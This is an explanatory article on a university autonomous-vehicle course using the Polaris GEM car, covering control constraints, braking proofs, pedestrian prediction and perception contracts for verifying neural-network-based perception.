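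Q, R, S and P are weights that the students choose. Suppose the weight on sideways offset is 4 and the weight on a change of steering is 10. Staying half a metre off centre for one step adds a penalty of 4 × 0.5² = 1, while changing the steering by 0.2 radians adds 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. If that change would remove the offset, the program makes it. With a steering weight of 30, the change would add 1.2, so over this single step the program would keep the car off centre.

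Constraints don't allow such trade-offs, so a plan that passes too close to a cone is rejected however smooth it is. Every plan must respect the limits on steering and acceleration, follow the car's approximate equations of motion, stay in the drivable area and keep a minimum distance from every detected obstacle. The distance constraint makes the problem harder to solve, because the car can pass a cone on the left or on the right but the average of those two paths hits it. The team therefore planned to replace the problem at each update with a simpler one that has only linear constraints, which in effect commits the car to one side of the cone.

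The final constraint requires the plan to end within a small distance of the goal. The GEM covers less than 35 metres in three seconds at top speed, so no three-second plan can satisfy this constraint if the goal is 100 metres away. The program needs intermediate targets, or it must apply the constraint only near the end of the trip. The team did plan separate logic for the final approach.

Constraints on the next few seconds also don't guarantee that a safe plan will exist afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 11 metres from an obstacle, and must stay at least 2 metres away from it. Braking at its maximum of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop but has only 9, so it is already too late to stop in time. A program that looks only one second ahead can still approve a plan to brake at 2 metres per second squared, because the car would travel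 9 metres in that second and satisfy every constraint.

Looking further ahead solves this for stationary obstacles. With the same brakes, the GEM needs about 2.2 seconds to stop from its top speed, so a three-second horizon would be long enough. Another solution is to require every plan to end in a state from which the car can stop safely. The set of such states serves the same purpose as the inductive invariant in the braking proof. With either solution, the program can only avoid obstacles that the perception software has reported.

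The team's weekly log mostly covers more basic problems. The students completed safety training and set up the simulator in the week of 23 March and had their code on the car a week later. In the week of 6 April, they began recording the car's sensor data so that they could test their software away from the car. The following week, they still couldn't transfer the recordings reliably, and the attempts corrupted three USB drives. They continued to debug the controller and the object detector in simulation. In the week of 20 April, with the final presentations due on 14 May, they were still planning to finish both and test them on the recordings.

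The team's simulation videos show the controller following a lane, stopping for an obstacle, and continuing when the way is clear, but there is no public record of whether the complete system worked on the car.

### Predicting where pedestrians will walk

In 2019, before the first GEM projects, Mitra, Driggs-Campbell and seven co-authors used the car to study pedestrians. They wanted the car to be able to pass people closely without braking every time someone was nearby, while still checking the danger mathematically. In spring 2020, the University of Illinois recommended their paper as reading for the class project.

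Du and colleagues worked in an indoor arena of 3,000 square feet, where radio beacons located the car to within 20 centimetres. A neural network drew a box around each pedestrian in the camera image, and the software calculated the distance from the width of the box, assuming that every person is 0.47 metres wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 10 metres away who looks only 40 centimetres wide fills 40 pixels, and the software would place that person at 11.75 metres. The researchers observed position errors of at most half a metre, but people of other builds, or people seen from the side, could produce larger ones.

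The researchers used a particle filter with 600 particles to predict a pedestrian's path. Each particle included a guess about where the pedestrian was going, either across the car's path or along it in one of two directions. The filter added up the particles' weights for each destination and chose the destination with the highest total. The software then predicted a path to it.

A monitor then computed where the car could be over the next three seconds if it kept trying to hold its speed. Students later did the same kind of calculation with Verse, but the monitor had to do it while the car was moving. It simulated the car from several points where it might currently be, and widened each simulated path by an amount the researchers had estimated in advance. If the widened paths overlapped the pedestrian's predicted path, which was also widened, the car braked.

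Du and colleagues wanted each calculation to take at most 100 milliseconds. Predicting three seconds ahead took 96 milliseconds, and predicting five seconds ahead took 163. To check accuracy, they replayed several simulations and counted how often the predicted region contained the car's actual position. With the smallest allowance for error in the starting position, the region contained the car at 95.8 percent of time steps for three-second predictions and 92.1 percent for five-second ones. Larger allowances raised the best figure to about 99 percent.

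These are good predictions, but a region that contained every reachable state would score 100 percent. Because of the misses, the monitor could approve a stretch of driving in which the car leaves the predicted region. This would not necessarily cause a collision, since the pedestrian may be somewhere else, but it weakens the guarantee.

The paper presents two cases with the real car. In one, a pedestrian walked beside the lane and the car drove past without braking. In the other, a pedestrian was about to cross and the car braked. The researchers acknowledged that they tested only situations in which the software correctly predicted the pedestrian's intention. The method depends heavily on that prediction. If the filter gives a 51 percent chance that someone will keep walking beside the lane and 49 percent that they will cross, the monitor checks only the first path. Checking every plausible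 path would be safer, but the car would brake more often.

Du and colleagues also had trouble synchronising the components, which noticeably affected the safety assessment. The gap in the lecture's braking proof is a small version of the same problem, since it also comes from the delay between sensing and acting.

### Demonstrations and evaluation

Earlier project instructions addressed safety more directly. In 2021, students had to build a complete system and "assess the safety and performance" of it, according to the University of Illinois. A team that replaced one of the car's existing modules had to keep the same inputs and outputs and show through experiments and analysis that performance and safety had improved. In fall 2022, the university listed "safety evaluation of lane-following control" among the possible features of a GEM project, along with parallel parking and stopping at signs.

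The six criteria for Robotaxi Summon in 2026 are all behaviours that a team can demonstrate, including staying in the drivable area for the whole journey, stopping for obstacles and halting close to the target. None requires a proof, a reachability calculation or a minimum number of successful runs. One criterion is that the car stops when it *detects* an obstacle or stop sign. Under a literal reading, a car that never detects a cone would meet this criterion, although a live demonstration would expose the failure.

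Assessment has also moved toward demonstrations. A written report made up half of the project grade in 2021 and 40 percent in fall 2022. By fall 2025, students no longer wrote a report, and their grade came from a pitch, a check-in and a final presentation with a two-minute video, according to the University of Illinois' *Projects* (2025). The presentation still had to focus on results and evaluation, and thoroughness of analysis was one of five grading criteria.

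Mitra also told students in the 2026 course to "build cool system and evaluate rigorously". The University of Illinois policies place "particular emphasis on rigorous evaluation" in the engineering of a complete autonomy stack, but list only presentation, results and organisation as the project's grading criteria. A team could earn credit for rigorous evaluation, but the published criteria don't define it.

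One good demonstration is not enough to show that a car is reliable. If a car has the same chance of failing on every run, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Twenty successes in a row would rule out rates above about 14 percent. A team could collect those in an afternoon if its car were ready, but judging by the Matrix log, it can be hard to have a car ready before the last weeks of the semester.

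It would be unreasonable to expect students to prove the whole system safe, since Mitra and his co-authors didn't do so for theirs, even with a simplified model of the car and two chosen situations. Students could still connect the opening lectures to the project with a smaller calculation. They could measure how hard the GEM brakes and how far away it reliably detects a cone, then use the repaired braking condition to set a speed limit. With braking of 3 metres per second squared, detection at 10 metres and ten control steps per second, the limit is about 5.3 metres per second, or 19 kilometres per hour. Braking is easy to measure on an empty lot, but the detection distance is much harder to establish because it depends on how a neural network responds to cones, light and backgrounds that the students may not have tested.

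## When the car sees through a neural network

The braking proof assumes a fixed sensing distance. When a neural network has to find the obstacle in a camera image, nobody can say exactly when that assumption holds. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why such networks are hard to verify: they can have billions of parameters, they lack a formal specification, and slight changes in the surroundings can alter their output.

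The missing specification is the most basic problem, because a proof needs a statement to prove, and a lane line can't be defined in terms of pixel brightness. The effect of the surroundings is easier to measure. TaxiNet, a Boeing network, estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading from camera images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports its accuracy as 91 percent on bright images and 54 percent on dark ones.

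The requirement for the whole car is much easier to write down. For example, in a lane 4 metres wide, the car must stay within 2 metres of the middle. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, including Mitra, worked backward from such a requirement to determine how wrong the network could be before the car might violate it.

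### The perception contract

This question led to the perception contract, a stated bound on what a perception module may output in each true state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, another paper from Mitra's group, define it as a function M that assigns a set of allowed outputs M(x) to each state x. For a given set of states and environments, M must meet two conditions:

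- **Conformance:** in every one of those states and environments, the module's actual output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement even if the module may return any value in M(x) at every step.

A very wide M makes conformance easy and correctness impossible, and a very narrow one does the opposite. The useful contracts lie in between. Correctness concerns the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it with the methods from the braking example. They have to test the network for conformance, but the contract gives them a definite pass or fail for each image.

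The braking example needs only a small extension. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by up to e metres in either direction, so that M(x) runs from the true gap minus e to the true gap plus e. The car brakes when the measured gap is at most d. At the last reading above d, the true gap is still more than d − e. The car then travels at most v₀ before the next reading and at most v₀²/a while braking, so it stops in time if

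d > v₀ + v₀²/a + e.

For a speed of 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared and an error of up to 5 metres, the sensing distance must exceed 105 metres instead of 100. By the same formula, if the car starts braking at a measured 110 metres, the camera's error must be less than 10 metres.

A constant error is a poor model for a camera, whose distance errors grow with distance, but M(x) can vary with the state. If the reading may be off by 5 percent of the true gap, d must exceed 1.05 × 100, which is 105 metres again. At 300 metres, the same camera could be off by 15 metres without causing a collision. But a camera that misses the obstacle altogether violates any such contract.

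Conformance has to hold in every state the system can reach, but the proof is supposed to establish which states those are. Li and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting with a very crude set that contains all the reachable states. In the braking model, the car never speeds up and the obstacle never moves, so whatever the camera does, the speed stays at or below v₀ and the gap never grows. Engineers can test the camera over all the states within those limits, and the proof then shows that the car stops before the obstacle. The induction from the braking proof still works because, at each step, conformance puts the reading in M(x) and correctness covers the car's next state.

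### Lane keeping with a simulated GEM

Hsieh and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated Polaris GEM e2, using the simulator from the 2019 pedestrian study. LaneNet, a lane-detection network, estimated the car's offset and angle, and a Stanley controller steered. The road was straight, and the car was at most 1.2 metres off centre and 15 degrees off the lane's direction.

The researchers divided these states into a grid, with 160 cells at its finest. For each cell they collected at least 300 images, taken on two-, four- and six-lane roads by day and at dawn, and fitted a linear formula for LaneNet's typical output. An optimisation program then computed how far an output could be from the typical value before the car's tracking error, a combination of offset and angle, might increase. For example, if LaneNet typically returns 0.9 metres when the car is 1 metre off centre, and any value from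 0.4 to 1.7 metres leads to acceptable steering, the allowed deviation is 0.5 metres, the distance to the nearer limit.

This construction guarantees correctness, and the researchers confirmed that correctness with a program that checks C code. They measured conformance as the share of LaneNet's outputs that fell within the bound. Conformance exceeded 90 percent in several cells of the finest grid but was very low in a diagonal band of cells where the tracking error was already close to zero. The proof required that this error never increase, so almost any mistake by LaneNet in those cells violated the contract.

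Hsieh and colleagues consider this a minor problem near the lane centre, where the car is in no danger. That is reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover those states. Requiring the car only to stay in its lane, rather than to move closer to the centre at every step, would probably allow a more useful contract. Hsieh's team found the same pattern with a simulated farm robot driving between rows of crops.

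They also warn against reading 90 percent conformance as a 90 percent chance of safety, because they sampled states and conditions evenly, and these don't occur equally often in real driving. Conformance rose when they tested only on two-lane roads, so a narrower operating design domain allowed a stronger claim.

### Landing an aircraft in changing light

Li and colleagues built the contract in the opposite order for their study of automatic landing. They fitted the bound to the perception module's actual outputs, checked whether the system was safe, and removed difficult lighting conditions if it wasn't.

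A simulated aircraft approached a runway from more than 2 kilometres away. A neural network marked known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turned them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft had to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on its way down. The researchers varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

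The algorithm fits a bound that should contain at least 90 percent of the estimates. It then uses Verse, the tool from MP0, to compute where the aircraft could go if each estimate could be anywhere within the bound. If some of those positions are outside the boxes, it splits the set of starting positions, drops lighting conditions and tries again. If all the possible positions at some moment are outside the boxes, it returns a counterexample.

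After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of conditions in which it could prove the landing safe. The set had an irregular shape. Dim light generally made the estimates worse, but so did the sun at certain angles in normal light, when glare hid the runway markings. A simple minimum brightness would not have excluded that glare. In moderately dim light, the sun at the same angles improved the estimates.

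All 30 simulated landings in the accepted conditions met the requirement, which rules out a failure rate above about 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. In the rejected conditions, 8 out of 10 failed. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed. The group also tested a simulated racing drone in fog and poor light. It met the requirement in all 20 runs under accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 under rejected ones.

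The proof does not fully explain the successful landings, though. They produced about 30,000 position estimates, of which 98.6 percent were within the bound. The other 410 or so were outside it, an average of 14 per landing, and the proof assumes there are none. The aircraft presumably still landed successfully because one bad estimate hardly changes its path before the next estimate arrives.

The braking condition can allow for such mistakes explicitly. If up to k readings during an approach violate the contract, each can cost the car one step of braking, and the condition becomes

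d > (k + 1)v₀ + v₀²/a + e.

With one-second steps, two bad readings raise the required distance from 105 to 145 metres. With 20 readings a second, each bad reading adds only 1 metre, but half a second of glare can spoil ten in a row. Engineers therefore need to know how often bad readings occur and how they cluster.

### From a reading to the possible true states

An ordinary contract starts from the true state, but a car on the road has only the reading. An inverse contract uses that reading to give the set of true states that could have produced it. In the braking example, a reading of 105 metres means the true gap is between 100 and 110 metres, and a cautious controller would act as if the gap were 100.

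Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested this on a real quadcopter in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors within 5 centimetres of a landing pad's centre in each horizontal direction and no more than 5 centimetres above it. Standard vision software estimated the pad's position from a printed marker. The neural network in this experiment was the contract. The researchers trained it on 5,000 measurements to return an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position, and penalised it for ellipsoids that missed that position or were large.

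If the ellipsoid was too large for a safe landing, the quadcopter flew to its edge and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while a version that used only its first measurement failed in 9. The algorithm does not guarantee that a new measurement will be better, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring and never land.

Most of the error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the motion-capture system that located the quadcopter. With the camera settings from training, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position 0.19 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues then made a small software change, increasing the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, which raised the miss rate to 11 percent and made the contract unreliable.

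*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The simulated car drove 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. It completed all of them safely when it had perfect information, but only the nine in clear weather when it relied on neural networks. The experiments may be older than the paper's date suggests, because it calls perception contracts "recently invented" and uses an object detector from 2023.

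The researchers then had the software consider a predicted set of states that could explain each reading and act on the riskiest one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the trips by only 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set.

The correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with a simple geometric controller, but in only 12 with a Stanley controller and 6 with pure pursuit. This may be because Miao and colleagues collected their training data with a safe controller, and a controller that strays further may reach states that the data doesn't cover.

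### What a sampled contract can guarantee

These experiments point to the main objection: a contract learned from samples holds only with some probability, and only in conditions like those sampled. Li and colleagues address the probability with Hoeffding's inequality. With n samples and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true conformance p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where p̂ is the measured conformance. For a margin of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.001, this requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, whereas they fitted theirs to the same samples. Testing it on a fresh set would avoid this problem.

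To show 99.99 percent conformance at the same confidence level, engineers would need about 69,000 random images with no violations. Even then, a camera taking 30 images a second could produce a bad reading every five or six minutes. Making such readings rare enough by sampling alone soon runs into the same problem as test driving.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution they sampled stays the same in use. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues from the University of Florida and Mitra's group propose a guarantee that weakens as conditions change. They divide the states into small regions and estimate a range for the probability of each perception error in each region. A program then computes the lowest chance of success that these ranges allow. With data from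 a new environment, they calculate how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges.

The result gives a confidence level and a minimum success rate, as in "we are 90 percent confident that the system succeeds at least 80 percent of the time". In a simple simulation, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The method guaranteed at least a 69 percent chance of success from the far corner and at least 84 percent from a closer start. These guarantees are far below what a road vehicle needs.

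Peper and colleagues recommend using the median over all regions as the confidence figure for the whole system, because a few regions with little data can make the minimum misleadingly low. However, their theorem covers the minimum. The median might hardly change if a camera failed completely in a tenth of the regions, for example under bridges.

Watson and colleagues, who are not from Mitra's group, object that contracts cannot quantify safety when a component fails to meet them. They instead estimate error probabilities for each condition, such as bright or dark, and compute a bound on the risk for any sequence of conditions. The bound is useful even when the network is unreliable, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative data for each.

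*CUBICS* (2026) takes a related approach, with a separate safety contract for each situation. Its guarantees are degrees of belief based on evidence such as field data and expert judgement. So far, its evaluation covers only individual components.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) leaves the network unverified and pairs it with a simpler safety layer that engineers can verify and that tolerates the network's mistakes while the system is running. In a car, this layer could be a lidar program that brakes for anything solid in the lane. The approach is attractive if such a layer is available, but engineers then have to know the limits of its sensor.

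### A proof with every code change

In his lecture of 22 January 2026, Mitra noted that no standard exists for checking the correctness of automatic emergency braking. On the same slide, he hoped that every code change would come with a proof. The slide doesn't mention neural networks, and a proof about the code alone would not be enough for a car that relies on one.

Contracts would at least let engineers check the braking program and the neural network separately. If an engineer changes the braking program, a computer can recheck its correctness using the old contract, provided the car stays within the states where the camera was tested. If the engineer retrains the network, the proof still holds and only conformance needs new tests. With a simulated camera, both checks could run automatically, but they would not guarantee that every commit is correct. If each conformance test has a 0.1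 percent chance of passing an inadequate contract, about one in a thousand such contracts would pass.

The 2026 course teaches most of what students would need to understand this research, including inductive invariants, neural networks and Verse. But no lecture title in the schedule mentions perception contracts or any other way of verifying a system that contains a neural network. A guest lecture or one session without an announced topic could have covered the subject.

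Adding the error term e to the lecture's braking proof would take a few more lines of algebra. Students could then measure such an error in MP1's lane detector by comparing its output with the car's true position in the simulator under different lighting.
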